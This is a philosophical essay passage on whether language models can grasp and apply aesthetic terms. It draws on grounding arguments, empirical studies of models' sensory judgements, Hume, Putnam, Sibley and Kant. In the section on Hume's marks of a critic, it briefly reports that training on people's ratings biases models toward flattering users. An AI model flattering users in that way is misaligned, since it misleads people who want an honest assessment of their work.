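The axioms therefore do not determine which pictures are painterly. Suppose one system calls Rembrandt's pictures painterly and open and Dürer's linear and closed, as art historians do, and another applies all four words the other way round. The two systems would agree on every theorem, and the second could not discover its mistake by deduction. Frege raised a similar difficulty when he told Hilbert that he could not decide from Hilbert's definitions whether his pocket watch was a point.

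One fact about actual pictures is enough to break the symmetry. Suppose the theory also states that Dürer's pictures are more linear than Rembrandt's, which makes Rembrandt's more painterly than Dürer's. Exchanging the terms would make Dürer's more painterly than Rembrandt's. If both were true, Dürer's pictures would be more painterly than themselves, which is impossible in a strict order. This rules out the backwards reading. The system can also infer, without being told, that Rembrandt's pictures are more open than Dürer's.

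The fact that Dürer's pictures are more linear than Rembrandt's distinguishes "linear" from "painterly" only if the names "Dürer" and "Rembrandt" are already connected to the right pictures. If the names are just two more words in the theory, someone can swap them along with the style terms. "Dürer's pictures are more linear than Rembrandt's" then becomes "Rembrandt's pictures are more painterly than Dürer's", which is also a theorem. Adding another sentence therefore does not remove the symmetry, and the system needs some grounding, meaning a connection between words and the things or perceptions they are about.

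A single anchor also allows other mistakes. Dürer died in 1528 and Rembrandt was born in 1606, so a system that took both "more linear" and "more closed" to mean "earlier" would satisfy all four axioms and get the anchor right. A second anchor could correct this mistake. For instance, Ingres is more linear than Rembrandt, although he worked about two centuries later.

Reasoning within the theory also cannot show that an axiom is false, and the third axiom seems to be false of modern art. Elgammal, Mazzone and colleagues (2018), in *The Shape of Art History in the Eyes of the Machine*, trained neural networks to sort about 77,000 paintings into 20 styles. They compared how the networks arranged paintings with art historians' ratings of 1,000 works on Wölfflin's pairs. Along the main dimension in one network, Cubist and abstract works were at the end associated with linear but open form, and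 some Baroque paintings were at the painterly and closed end. The correlations were weak, at about 0.23 and 0.24, but one exception is enough to make an axiom about all pictures false. Piet Mondrian's grids of straight black lines, for example, are plainly linear, but their form is open because they seem to continue beyond the edges of the canvas.

Another dimension in the same network separated Renaissance from Baroque painting much as Wölfflin had. His claim may be a fair generalisation about style in the two periods he studied, even though it fails as a law about all pictures. To discover this limit, someone has to look at Mondrian's paintings or read an author who has.

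### Duality and Newman's objection

Projective geometry has a symmetry similar to the toy theory's, though it is a much richer branch of mathematics. It studies the properties of figures that perspective drawing preserves, and it adds points at infinity where parallel lines meet. In the projective plane, any two points lie on exactly one line and any two lines meet in exactly one point. If you swap "point" and "line" in a theorem, and adjust the verbs to match, the result is always another theorem.

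Pascal's theorem, from the seventeenth century, concerns a hexagon whose corners all lie on an ellipse. The three pairs of opposite sides, when extended, meet in three points that lie on one line. Exchanging "point" and "line" turns this into Brianchon's theorem, published in 1806, about a hexagon whose sides all touch an ellipse. The three lines joining its opposite corners meet in one point. A student who knew only the axioms could prove both theorems without knowing which of the two words referred to the dots on the page.

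The symmetry between points and lines disappears in Euclidean geometry, where two points always share a line but two parallel lines share no point. Adding more relations can therefore sometimes rule out a reading that swaps the two terms, even without grounding such as showing the student a dot.

Actual discussion of art contains far more relations between terms than four axioms do. Critics connect painterly pictures with blurred edges and Venice, and linear ones with sharp edges and Florence. Someone who swapped "painterly" and "linear" would also have to swap "blurred" and "sharp", and "Venice" and "Florence", to keep these relations intact. Eventually the swaps would produce sentences that nobody accepts, such as "Florence is built on a lagoon". A language model learns from so many sentences that any such set of swaps is very unlikely to preserve all the relations between its words.

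The mathematician Max Newman raised a harder problem in 1928. Bertrand Russell had argued in *The Analysis of Matter* (1927) that we know only the structure of the physical world. Newman replied that this would be almost no knowledge, and Russell conceded the point. If you rank four paintings from most to least painterly, you can pair each one with a potato and say that one potato "outranks" another when its painting is more painterly. The potatoes then have the same structure as the paintings. So if all you know about four objects is that some relation or other gives them this structure, you know only that there are four of them.

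A richer theory faces the same objection, because anyone can copy its pattern onto any other collection of the same size. The usual reply is to limit which relations count. Russell could have said that we are directly aware of some relations, such as one patch of colour being to the left of another. David Lewis later proposed that words tend to refer to natural properties and relations, the ones that mark real similarities between things. "Outranks" does not mark a real similarity when it is applied to the potatoes.

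Lewis's proposal suits a term like "mass" better than an aesthetic term. A heron, a signature and a chess combination can all be graceful, and it is unclear what they have in common apart from the impression they make on people. If they have no other common feature, the relations between "graceful" and other terms cannot determine what the word refers to in the way Lewis proposed, and something else has to connect the word with graceful things.

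### The Chinese room and the grounding problem

Newman's objection is about what makes a theory describe one thing and not another. In 1980 the philosopher John Searle raised a different question, whether working with symbols could amount to understanding them. He imagined himself in a room with a rulebook written in English. People outside pass in questions in Chinese, and the rulebook tells him which characters to pass back, going only by their shapes. His answers are as good as a native speaker's, but he does not understand Chinese. Searle concluded that a computer would not understand Chinese merely by running the rulebook as a program.

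One reply is that the man is only part of the system, and the whole system of man, rulebook and notes may understand Chinese. Searle answered that he could memorise the rules and do everything in his head, and still not understand Chinese. Another reply is to put the program in a robot with cameras. Searle answered that the cameras' signals would reach him as more symbols. If he is right about this, giving a language model pictures would not by itself make it understand the word "painterly".

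Whatever Searle's argument proves about understanding, it does not rule out competence, because Searle assumes that the room's answers are good. If someone asks whether Rembrandt is more open in form than Dürer, the room gives a correct answer with sensible reasons. So the argument does not show that a system without understanding would say false or clumsy things about art. It also does not show that anyone could write the room's rulebook from relations between words alone.

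The cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad asked in 1990 how symbols could get their meaning. *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (2026) summarises his analogy of someone trying to learn Chinese from a Chinese-to-Chinese dictionary. Each definition leads only to more characters, so the learner never reaches anything outside the dictionary. Harnad's solution was to connect some symbols to sensory representations. Other words can then be connected indirectly, through descriptions that use those symbols. Someone who can recognise horses and stripes, and is told that a zebra looks like a horse with stripes, can recognise a zebra at the zoo.

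Trott points out in *Humans, LLMs, and the symbol grounding problem (pt. 1)* that text-only language models closely match Harnad's puzzle, because they represent a word by the other words it appears with. Emily Bender and Alexander Koller made the same complaint about such models in 2020 with a story about an octopus. Two people on separate islands send each other messages through an undersea cable. The octopus taps the cable, learns which messages tend to follow which, and eventually answers in place of one of them. It can use the word "coconut" perfectly well, but knowing which words appear near "coconut" wouldn't help it pick out a coconut from a pile of objects. Bender and Koller concluded that a system trained only on the form of language has no way to learn meaning.

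An octopus that had tapped a cable carrying messages about art would be in a similar position. It might say correctly that Rembrandt is more painterly than Dürer and yet be unable to sort their pictures into two piles. In terms of the four grades of competence, it could generalise about styles of painting that it could not recognise. It would do better with literature, because the cable carries words. The octopus would have examples of both terse and long-winded prose, and it could learn to connect the word "terse" with the terse examples.

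Piantadosi and Hill (2022), in *Meaning without reference in large language models*, object that Bender and Koller assume meaning depends on reference, the connection between words and things. They defend a version of the inferential-role account, on which a word's meaning lies mainly in how its concept relates to other concepts in a person's thinking. Most people who use the equation "force equals mass times acceleration" cannot say what forces and masses ultimately are, but they are not talking nonsense. "Justice" and "wit" are meaningful although there is no object to point at, and "perpetual motion machine" is meaningful although no such machine could exist.

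Piantadosi and Hill's main example is a postage stamp. Stamps could be made of glass, be larger than a house or exist only online. Something is a stamp, roughly, because you pay for it and attach it to a letter to have the letter delivered. A system that connects "stamp" with "pay", "letter" and "deliver" in the right way has therefore learned an important part of what the word means. They argue that a system can learn these connections from text because human concepts shaped the text, much as astronomers can work out gravity from the moon's path because gravity shapes that path.

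The stamp example works so well because a stamp's appearance hardly matters, whereas appearance is nearly all that matters for "garish". "Wit" is closer to the vocabulary of criticism, but someone who knew every connection between "wit", "humour" and "surprise" and still could not tell a witty remark from a dull one would lack the ability a critic most needs. Piantadosi and Hill allow for this, since they treat reference as one part of a word's role, which matters for some concepts and not for others, and accept that the octopus lacks the parts that involve physical appearance. Their view therefore supports the claim that a text-only system grasps some of the meaning of aesthetic terms, but it does not show that such a system grasps the part that lets people apply those terms to pictures.

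Other replies question whether text-only models lack grounding. According to *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?*, Coelho Mollo and Millière argue that a language model can meet the conditions for reference without a body, and Pavlick thinks it is too early to decide before researchers have described what the models represent internally. The paper itself compares meaning to a codebook. Text can teach a model which entries are similar and how they combine, but it does not contain what the entries stand for. The toy theory of style led to much the same result.

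### What models learn about the senses from text

Researchers can measure how many of these relations a model can learn from text. *Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features* (Xu, Peng and colleagues, 2025) compared people's ratings of about 4,400 words with ratings from language models given the same instructions. The human ratings came from two surveys, with 829 and 3,500 participants. Seven of the rating scales were fairly general, such as how pleasant or exciting a thing is. Six measured how much people experience it through a particular sense, and five measured how much they experience it through actions with a particular part of the body.

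The researchers checked whether each model agreed with individual people about as well as people agreed with one another. GPT-3.5, which had learned only from text, did so on four of the seven general scales, and Google's text-only PaLM did so on two. Neither did so on any of the eleven scales for senses and actions. This gap is relevant to aesthetics because when GPT-3.5 rated how good or bad things are, its ratings had a correlation of 0.90 with people's average ratings. It seems easier to learn from text that people like roses than how much of the experience of a rose is its smell.

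Training on images may help. GPT-4, which was trained on images as well as text, matched people on all seven general scales, four of the six sensory scales and two of the five action scales. It improved over GPT-3.5 most on the scales most closely tied to vision. But GPT-4 also differed from GPT-3.5 in other ways, and the link between improvement and vision was much weaker when Xu and colleagues compared PaLM with Google's later model Gemini.

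Text-only models seem to do better at judging which sensations resemble each other. Marjieh, Sucholutsky and colleagues (2023), in *Large language models predict human sensory judgments across six modalities*, asked models to rate the similarity of pairs of colours, notes, tastes and other stimuli. GPT-3.5's ratings correlated with people's at 0.89 for loudness, 0.54 for taste and 0.42 for the timbres of twelve instruments. For pitch, loudness and colour, every model's correlation was above 0.6. GPT-3, another text-only model, rated notes an octave apart as unusually similar, as Western listeners tend to do.

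Some of this success may come from arithmetic. The researchers gave the models colours as hex codes, such as #FF0000 for pure red, which state how much red, green and blue a colour contains. A model can compare two such codes without knowing how the colours look. Pitch and loudness are also easy to express as numbers. The sound of an oboe cannot be calculated from the word "oboe" in this way, and timbre, which matters a great deal in talk about music, had the lowest correlation.

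Other researchers have examined models' internal activity. *Beyond Color Geometry* (2026) describes earlier evidence that text-only models capture aspects of CIELAB, a standard colour map on which the distance between two colours roughly matches how different they look. In *Geometry of Human Perceptual Domains Emerges Transiently in LLM Representations*, Singh and Chopra (2026) gave four models short prompts about colours, notes, tastes and emotions and recorded the activity in each successive layer of processing. In the middle layers, the colours formed a circle like the colour wheel and the notes lay along an arc in order of pitch. These patterns faded in later layers, although the arrangement of emotions lasted longer. The prompts again gave the colours as hex codes. Singh and Chopra warn that a similar arrangement is not evidence of human-like perception.

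Results are less impressive when the models are given people's own names for colours. *Probing the Geometry of Color Representations in Multilingual Language Models* (Loyola, Marrese-Taylor and Hoyos-Idrobo, 2026) compared the similarities between such names inside five text-only models with the similarities between the actual colours. The names ranged from "dark green" to "garden's darkest night". In samples of 122 English names, mostly plain ones, the best layers scored between 0.20 and 0.26 and the final layers between 0.08 and 0.17, where 1 is a perfect match. Scores were three to four times higher for names that contained a basic colour word such as "red" than for names that did not. Loyola and colleagues conclude that the models have learned how people name colours more than how colours look.

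Yet a simple classifier using the internal activity of one of these models could tell warm colours from cool ones with 96.7% accuracy. The two results are compatible because warm and cool are broad categories, and a word like "orange" or "blue" is usually enough to tell which one a colour belongs to. A critic may need little more than this to say that one painter's palette is warmer than another's, but needs much finer distinctions to say that a particular pink spoils the red beside it. People blind from birth also learn a good deal about colour from conversation.

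A model may also represent a relation without using it as people do. In *The Grounding Gap*, Chlapanis, Menis Mastromichalakis and Papadimitriou (2026) asked 21 models to list four things that came to mind for each of 293 abstract nouns. They sorted the answers into kinds, such as sensations, feelings and word associations, and compared the mixture for each noun with the mixture people gave. The best model reached a correlation of 0.38, against an estimated 0.97 between two groups of people. The models gave more word associations and fewer feelings than people did. When asked instead to rate words for their links to the senses, emotions and so on, the best model came within about 0.1 of human agreement. A model might therefore answer correctly when asked whether a requiem is connected with grief, but be less likely than a person to mention grief when describing one.

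Neither larger models nor models that take in images reliably did better at listing, so the gap does not seem to come simply from a lack of images. Part of it may come from how developers train models to answer questions, since the models resembled one another much more than they resembled people.

Piantadosi and Hill cite work by Patel and Pavlick in which a few examples connecting words with what they describe were enough for language models to connect the rest of their vocabulary for that subject. This is what one would expect if the models had already learned the right relations between the words and needed only to learn how those relations matched the things described.

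CLIP, a model that had learned to match pictures with captions, needed further training to apply Wölfflin's own terms. In *WP-CLIP*, Ghildyal, Wang and Liu (2025) found that its scores for his five pairs had almost no correlation with human ratings, between -0.06 and 0.06. They then trained it further on 1,000 paintings that people had rated on the five pairs, and tested it on 800 computer-generated pictures. The correlations rose to between 0.30 and 0.57, with the highest for linear versus painterly. CLIP had already processed a vast number of pictures, but that did not help with these terms until it had examples connecting them with pictures. The improvement can be explained without supposing that CLIP felt anything.

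Ghildyal and colleagues also tested Gemini 2.5 Pro, a general-purpose model from 2025. It was shown pairs of pictures and had to say, for example, which was more linear. In a first trial with popular paintings, which may well be described in its training data, it got every pair right. With computer-generated pictures, it was right 57% of the time when people's ratings differed by about one point on a five-point scale, and 65% when they differed by about two. Guessing would give 50%. At these two levels of difference, it got 17 and 18 pairs out of 20 right on linear versus painterly, but only 10 and 12 on closed versus open form.

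## The view that the competence is borrowed from people who feel

On the third view, anything discerning that a system without feelings can say about art depends on a record left by people who felt something. CLIP, for example, could apply Wölfflin's terms only after further training on ratings from people who had looked at the paintings.

Language models learn the word "graceful" from people, as children do. The controversial claim is that the model's dependence on people never ends. A child who has learned the word can find grace in dances nobody has described, and can come to disagree with her teachers. On the borrowing view, a system that feels nothing can extend or correct its talk of grace only by drawing on more human responses.

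### Hume's critics

The view goes back to Hume's *Of the Standard of Taste* (1757), which holds that beauty exists only in the minds of people who contemplate things, not in the things themselves. A feeling represents nothing beyond itself, so it seems that nobody's feeling about a poem could be mistaken. Yet Hume thinks that ranking John Ogilby, a minor poet, with Milton is as absurd as saying that a molehill is as high as a mountain.

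Hume's solution is that some qualities in objects are naturally fitted to produce certain feelings in people, though many people are poor at noticing them. He illustrates this with a story from *Don Quixote*. Two men taste wine from a barrel and call it good, except that one notices a slight taste of leather and the other a taste of iron. The bystanders laugh until someone empties the barrel and finds an old key on a leather thong. Good critics of art similarly detect what others miss. Hume says they have delicacy of taste, practice, experience in comparing works, freedom from prejudice, and good sense, and that their joint verdict is the standard of taste.

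On this theory, a poem is beautiful because of how qualified people respond to it. Someone else can know or predict their responses, so a system without feelings could be right about beauty. But there would be no beauty if nobody had ever felt anything.

Critics have accused Hume of arguing in a circle. *Not Circular* (Windsor 2023) quotes Peter Kivy's version of the charge, in which good works are those that good critics approve, good critics are those with the five marks, and critics with the five marks are those who approve good works. If Hume's account offered only this circle, nobody could use it to tell which critics a system should learn from.

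Windsor replies that Hume has a separate way to identify good works, by whether they last. Homer pleased readers in ancient Athens and still pleased them in Hume's London. People can draw general principles from such works and use them to test critics. In Caravaggio's *The Supper at Emmaus*, for example, a disciple's receding hand is too large. A viewer who notices this and can support the criticism with a principle others accept has given some evidence of delicacy. The principles have exceptions, since an oversized hand might not be a fault in a Cubist picture.

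This answers the charge of circularity, although the test of time can take centuries. Windsor points out that Caravaggio fell out of favour in the mid-seventeenth century and was not rediscovered until the early twentieth.

### Which of the five marks a model could have

Of the qualities Hume requires in a critic, good sense is probably the easiest for a model to have. Hume uses the term for the ability to see how the parts of a work fit together and whether they serve its purpose, and he assigns this ability to reason. Noticing that a character in a tragedy acts in a way that doesn't fit her situation does not obviously require feeling.

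A critic free from prejudice sets aside friendships and rivalries and judges a work from the position of its intended audience. A model has no rivals, but it can absorb prejudices from its sources. One trained only on writing from the 1850s would probably undervalue Caravaggio. Training on people's ratings can also bias a model towards flattery, because raters often like agreement. Reynolds (2026), in *Grounding Without Corrective Control*, describes this as accurately tracking the wrong target. The model has learned what raters approve of, but the user wanted to know whether his poem was any good.

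Practice and comparison are harder to classify. Hume says that practice makes a person's *feeling* more exact, and that an inferior work gives pain to someone used to better ones. A model may have processed more reviews and pictures than any critic could in a lifetime, and it can learn from such exposure to make finer distinctions, as CLIP did, without anything we have reason to call pain. Windsor treats practice and comparison as procedures for improving taste, so their value depends on what there is to improve.

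Delicacy is therefore the mark that matters most, and Windsor argues that it requires the critic both to notice a quality and to respond to it with approval or dislike. A chemical sensor could have detected the iron in the wine, but its reading would not imply that iron makes wine worse. A smoky taste is a fault in most wines and a merit in many whiskies, and only people's responses make it one or the other. A model could notice qualities itself, at least when it has the work as input, but it would have to borrow the response by learning from reviews which one is usual.

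Hume also accepts that two good critics can differ without either being at fault. A reader's favourite author may be Ovid at twenty, Horace at forty and Tacitus at fifty. *The Chief Business of the True Judges in Hume's Standard of Taste* (2024) argues that the critics' joint verdict sets the standard because it includes such differences, not because the critics all agree. A model that has borrowed its competence from readers of every age might therefore describe the whole range better than a fifty-year-old who no longer enjoys Ovid.

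### Meaning grace by "graceful"

Borrowing may also explain how a model's words refer to things. Hilary Putnam wrote in *The Meaning of "Meaning"* (1975) that he could not tell an elm from a beech and that his concepts of the two trees were exactly the same, yet his word "elm" still referred to elms. He explained this by a division of linguistic labour, in which some people can recognise elms or test gold and everyone else relies on them. He compared such words to a steamship, which takes many people to operate.

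Mandelkern and Linzen (2023), in *Do Language Models' Words Refer?*, apply this idea to language models. They imagine a student called Luke whose only information about the mathematician Giuseppe Peano is a sentence falsely crediting him with Kurt Gödel's proof that arithmetic is incomplete. When Luke repeats the sentence, he is still talking about Peano, because he got the name from people whose use of it goes back to Peano. Ants that happened to trace the same sentence in the sand would not be saying anything about anyone. Models learn from text that has this kind of history, so Mandelkern and Linzen think that models may be more like Luke than like the ants, though they do not claim to have settled the matter.

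If they are right, this helps with the toy theory of style, in which one system applied "painterly" and "linear" backwards and could not discover its mistake from the axioms. If the system got these words from art historians, its "painterly" refers to what they call painterly. Its claim that Dürer is painterly is then false, rather than true in a private language. Similarly, a model that describes a dancer as graceful would be talking about grace, and could be right.

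One objection concerns intentions. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) points out that Putnam's speakers must intend to refer to the same kind of thing as other people do, and it is controversial whether models can have such intentions. Mandelkern and Linzen reply to a more demanding version of the objection, which requires a speaker to intend to refer to whatever fits his beliefs. Luke's beliefs about "Peano" fit Gödel, but he still refers to Peano. It is harder to dismiss the weaker requirement that a speaker intend to use a word as others use it.

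Even if a model's word "grace" refers to grace, the model may not be good at judging which things are graceful. Putnam's word "elm" referred to elms, even though he could not tell an elm from a beech.

"Graceful" also differs from "elm" in what experts base their judgments on. Botanists could discover that everyone, including botanists, had misclassified certain trees, but it is hard to imagine discovering that all the dancers whom experienced audiences find graceful are really clumsy. If Hume is right, experts on grace ultimately rely on their trained responses, so anyone who defers to them is borrowing their feelings as well as their knowledge. It is also less clear who the experts on grace are. Hume observed that everyone praises elegance in writing but that critics mean different things by it when they discuss particular works. Mandelkern and Linzen accept that a model may belong to many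 speech communities at once, which could make the reference of some of its words indeterminate. That seems a bigger problem for "elegant" than for "elm".

### Whether anyone vouches for the words

When a critic writes that a quartet's slow opening is murky, readers can ask what she heard. If they listen and disagree, they may trust her less next time. *Testimony* usually means a statement that somebody stands behind in this way. *LLM-generated text is not testimony* (2025), an essay by TsviBT, argues that no mind stands behind a model's text. Nobody stakes a reputation on it, and readers cannot cross-examine its author or trace its claims back to a witness. They get an unsourced summary of what people generally say.

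Butlin and Viebahn (2025) reach a related conclusion in *AI assertion*. They hold that to assert something, a speaker must produce outputs whose function is to describe, and the people it deals with must be able to sanction it. They argue that models with extra training for correctness may meet the first requirement but fail the second. People can still use a model to make assertions of their own. If a museum prints a model's description of a landscape on its wall, the museum vouches for the description, and ideally someone there has looked at the landscape.

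The usual reply is that information can be reliable without being sincere. *The Inconsistency Critique* (Petruzella, 2026) explains the philosophical distinction between an informant and a mere source of information. We check a thermometer's calibration, not its honesty. We could likewise check a model's descriptions of quartets against the scores and what experienced listeners hear, and trust the model to the extent that it had been right.

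Petruzella observes that people argue with chatbots, accept their corrections and get annoyed when they are evasive, which is not quite how people treat thermometers. Iizuka (2024), in *Taking It Not at Face Value*, finds problems with classing beliefs acquired from chatbots as beliefs acquired from instruments. The complaint that nobody can question the text has also become weaker for models that can take in images. If you doubt a model's remark about a painting, you can ask it to process the picture again and point to the brushstrokes the remark referred to.

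The reply about reliability holds for statements about the work, such as that the opening is murky, but not for "I found the opening moving". That sentence is true only if the speaker was moved, and people normally accept it because they assume the speaker is sincere. A model could often avoid the problem by saying that many listeners find the opening moving.

However, the reply doesn't refute the borrowing view. A thermometer has to be calibrated against something, such as the melting point of ice, and the only available standard for a word like "murky" or "moving" seems to be people's responses. A good record on familiar quartets also gives less reason to trust the model about unfamiliar kinds of work, where nobody has compared its remarks with what people hear.

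### A new art form and a change of taste

Two cases can test whether the dependence on people is permanent. Reynolds offers a useful way to think about them, although the theory is about facts in general, not art. Human text contains the effects of past correction, because reviewers looked again, readers objected, and better descriptions replaced worse ones. A model inherits these effects, and Reynolds calls this inheritance *derivative answerability*. *Live answerability* requires a current route by which a new discrepancy can affect what the system produces. A model that works only from its training has no such route once training ends. A camera, a search engine or a human reviewer can supply one, but only for the facts it gives access to.

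The first case is a model discussing an art form that its training data doesn't describe. Imagine showing a modern film to a multimodal model that has learned only from pictures and writing made before 1890. It would have no word for a cut, but neither did the first cinema audiences, who borrowed terms from the theatre and photography. The model could do the same. It could count the cuts, notice that one director cuts faster than another, and suggest that a sudden change of scene will be jarring, like a sudden change of key. It could therefore recognise and generalise about styles of film without help from people who had felt something at the cinema.

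Evaluation is harder. Audiences learned to follow rapid cutting and many found it exciting, but the model might infer from what earlier audiences said about plays that it would confuse people and spoil the story. Hullman, Holtzman and Gelman (2023), in *Artificial Intelligence and Aesthetic Judgment*, point out that new forms of art have changed how people interpret art, so old standards can be a poor guide. Her own excitement gives a person in the cinema some evidence that the model lacks. If Hume is right that people's responses have much in common, her reaction is a small sample of how others will react.

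Reynolds discusses an experiment that might suggest otherwise, in which Othello-GPT, a model trained only to predict legal moves in the board game Othello, developed an internal representation of the board. Models can thus infer much that their training data does not state. But the moves in Othello completely determine the position of the pieces, whereas the writing of 1889 does not determine how people will feel about a jump cut.

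The second case is a change of taste after training ends. A model trained on everything written before 1900 would have inherited Caravaggio's low reputation. With access to a search engine, it could later read that critics had changed their minds and revise its verdict. It would then be better informed but still following other people, because the change had to begin with someone who saw the paintings and found them magnificent when most writers disagreed.

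A model might still have contributed to the change. Hume says a bad critic can be silenced by getting him to accept a principle in cases where he feels its force, then showing him that it also applies where he does not. Critics in 1900 admired deep shadow in Rembrandt but complained of it in Caravaggio, and a model could have flagged this and prompted them to explain the difference. It could therefore help correct a taste that was inconsistent by its own standards, but it would have much less to contribute when people begin to enjoy something that their old principles gave them no reason to enjoy.

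These cases suggest that a critic needs some source of fresh responses like other people's, but they do not show that the responses have to be felt. A philosophical zombie would react to the film exactly as a person does and be just as good a guide to what audiences would like. The borrowing view is therefore most convincing about systems that learn their evaluations from records. It would not apply to a system that had its own human-like reactions to new works, even if those reactions involved no experience.

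### The recent dispute over taste, life and the body

Celine Nguyen's *Why We Like Things* (2026) surveys the debate over whether machines can have taste, which became fashionable in 2025 and 2026. It quotes the investor Paul Graham and OpenAI's president Greg Brockman, who both expect taste to become more valuable as AI makes it easier to produce things. It also quotes a reply by the literary scholar Leif Weatherby, who doubts that taste is the last thing reserved for humans, since models already incorporate people's judgements of taste from works of criticism and from people's ratings of the models' answers. This is evidence against the claim that models have no access to taste, but it is exactly what we would expect if their competence is borrowed from people.

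In a more theoretical 2026 paper, Chenyu Yang separates craft, which one can assess from within a field, from taste, which involves the body, social circumstances and personal identity of the people a work is for. No list drawn up in advance can include every circumstance that might matter. Text also leaves out part of the experience it records. Different experiences of a chapel can all produce the sentence "It felt cold and vast", and a reader cannot tell from the sentence which one the writer had. Yang concludes that language models have craft without taste, although they can handle most professional judgement, which consists of applying established frameworks. This limitation applies to current systems and might not affect every possible design.

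Arielli (2024), in *Made by and for humans?*, makes a similar point about programs that turn descriptions into pictures. Some moods and things people imagine may have no equivalent in words, and languages divide up emotions differently. Arielli adds that users can partly overcome this problem by refining a picture repeatedly, or by giving the program sketches and other images instead of words.

The argument from loss proves less than it seems to, because a lossy record may preserve exactly what a particular judgement needs. A score leaves out nearly everything about how a performance sounds, yet Kempfert and Wong could usually tell Haydn from Mozart using pitches and note lengths alone. Yang would need to show that text loses the things on which aesthetic judgements depend. Xu and colleagues provide some evidence that it does, since they found that text-only models matched people on several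 general scales but on none of the sensory ones. Models that process images and sound lose less, though a photograph still does not convey what it is like to walk round a heavy sculpture or stand in a cold chapel.

The claim is also awkward to test. Trott notes in *Language models and the ineffable* that the limits of learning from language are hard to assess when language is the only means of assessing them. If the missing part of experience never affected what people say about art, lacking it could not make a model's conversation about art worse. The argument therefore needs cases in which experience changes what people say about a new work in ways no one could have predicted from older writing. The best evidence would come from works like the first films, but such works are rare.

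Evidence from fiction is indirect, because writing stories is a different skill from discussing them. *SAGE* (2026), a framework for evaluating literary quality, found that stories by language models fell short by 1.68 standard deviations on emotional qualities, but by 2.40 and 2.68 on two other groups of qualities. Its explanation is that emotional patterns are common in the fiction that models learn from, whereas the other qualities require a writer to take a stance from a particular place in society. It argues that even formulaic pulp writers do this, so training on more fiction would not be enough to close the gap. It also mentions that scores for emotion may simply vary less between kinds of text. Another possible explanation is that developers train chatbots to be agreeable and avoid taking sides, which could remove the stance from their stories whether or not taking one requires lived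 experience.

In *LLMs Generate Kitsch*, Klinge, Ortlieb and Koller (2026) try to explain why people in controlled studies often rate works by models above works by humans, even though the same works can seem generic and hollow. They propose that models systematically produce kitsch because of how developers train them, and they found that readers did perceive model-written stories as kitschier once they accounted for what each reader meant by the word. Hume similarly describes a florid, superficial kind of beauty that pleases at first but soon palls. If developers train models on quick ratings, the models may be learning from first impressions, which Hume trusted least. In that case the hollowness would not show that taste needs a body, and developers might reduce it by collecting the opinions of people who had reread a story several times.

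## Whether aesthetic words can be applied to new works without taste

If people's responses set the standard for words like "graceful", a system without feelings can learn the words from records of those responses. But a competent speaker also has to apply "graceful" correctly to dances and vases that nobody has described yet. Sibley argued in *Aesthetic Concepts* that no set of rules enables a speaker to do this, and that it takes taste.

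### Sibley's argument from the lack of rules

Sibley starts with words that do have rules, some of them loose. "Square" has a strict rule, since a figure is square exactly when it has four equal sides and four right angles. "Intelligent" has a looser one, since no single ability is necessary but some combinations are enough. If a woman follows complicated instructions, weighs evidence well and solves difficult chess problems, nobody can sensibly deny that she is intelligent. Being good at chess can be a reason to call someone intelligent, but never a reason to call them unintelligent. Offer and acceptance are enough for a contract unless something such as fraud or duress cancels them, so a lawyer who has ruled out everything of that sort can conclude that a contract exists.

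"Delicate" does not work in any of these ways. A pale pink, gently curving, lightly mottled vase may be delicate, but it may also be insipid. Pale colours and slim shapes typically go with delicacy, but just as often they look washed out. Learning that there was no fraud helps the lawyer, but learning that the vase has no sharp angles or harsh colours does not help us decide whether it is delicate. Some features can even have opposite effects in different works. A regular metre makes one poem strong and another monotonous, and the shade that makes one picture delicate might spoil another.

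Sibley concludes that no description in non-aesthetic terms, however full, guarantees that a thing is delicate or graceful. He accepts that a description can rule out an aesthetic term. For example, a painting that consists only of a few bars of very pale blue and grey on a fawn background cannot be garish. He also allows a few marginal cases in which a description is enough, such as a face so warty and twisted that anyone who hears it described can be sure it is ugly.

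Relations between aesthetic terms are easier to state. *Aesthetic Appraisal*, a reply to Sibley, observes that people can often define one aesthetic term through others, and Sibley mentions that Johnson's dictionary defines "handsome" as "beautiful with dignity". A system could therefore reason from some aesthetic descriptions to others, as the view that relations between terms are enough would predict. It would still need a way to get from lines and colours to a first aesthetic description.

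Sibley denies that the rules for applying aesthetic words exist and are merely too complicated to write down. He thinks that even a huge collection of sample shades and curves would not supply the missing conditions, because a picture's delicacy depends on its exact combination of features, and a slight change might destroy that delicacy.

Sibley then imagines a man who lacks sensitivity and wants to hide it. The man observes carefully, works out generalisations about what people call delicate, and often says the right thing. But he can never be confident, because a small change in an object could ruin his calculations. If we told him that a clumsy vase was delicate and invented an explanation, he would not notice the deception. Even when the man is right, Sibley says, he "has not seen, but guessed". He also has no more reason to choose delicate things for himself than a deaf man has to avoid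 noisy places.

The description fits a language model rather well, except that the model has far more examples to work from.

### Kant on principles of taste

Kant had a different reason for denying that rules could establish beauty. Section 34 of *The Critique of Judgement* defines a principle of taste as a premise from which one could deduce that an object is beautiful. Kant calls such a principle absolutely impossible, because "I must feel the pleasure immediately". Sibley's argument is about how aesthetic words work and does not depend on pleasure. Someone who rejects the tie between beauty and pleasure, as Lopes does, can therefore reject Kant's argument and still accept Sibley's.

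Kant's denial also does not extend to general judgements. He says that we can form one, such as "All tulips are beautiful", by comparing many individual judgements, and that it is a logical judgement and not a judgement of taste. The claim that Haydn's quartets are wittier than Mozart's is presumably of the same kind, so a system that felt nothing could make it, provided that other people had judged the particular quartets. But Kant would not accept the system's verdict on a new quartet, because he refuses to base judgements of beauty on "a collection of votes", and a model that has learned from people's ratings has little else to base them on.

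### McDowell and the view from outside

John McDowell's *Non-Cognitivism and Rule-Following* (1981) makes a more general claim about words that both describe and evaluate, such as "cruel" or "garish". McDowell was opposing philosophers who separate the two functions. As *Disentangling the Thick Concept Argument* sets out their analysis, someone who applies such a word to a thing says that it has certain purely descriptive qualities, and expresses approval or disapproval of it because of them. If they were right, an outsider who disapproved of nothing could learn to spot those qualities and would then always know when to say "garish".

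Croom explains in *Thick Concepts, Non-Cognitivism, and Wittgenstein's Rule-Following Considerations* that McDowell's reply draws on Ludwig Wittgenstein's remarks about following a rule. A pupil who has learned to add two goes on from 1,000 to 1,002, though the examples in the lesson are equally consistent with a rule that changes after 1,000. On McDowell's reading, people continue in the same way because they share interests, reactions and a sense of what resembles what. The same may be true of "garish". Someone who does not share the outlook of people who care about garishness may see no feature common to the things they call garish, and so be unable to predict what they would call garish next.

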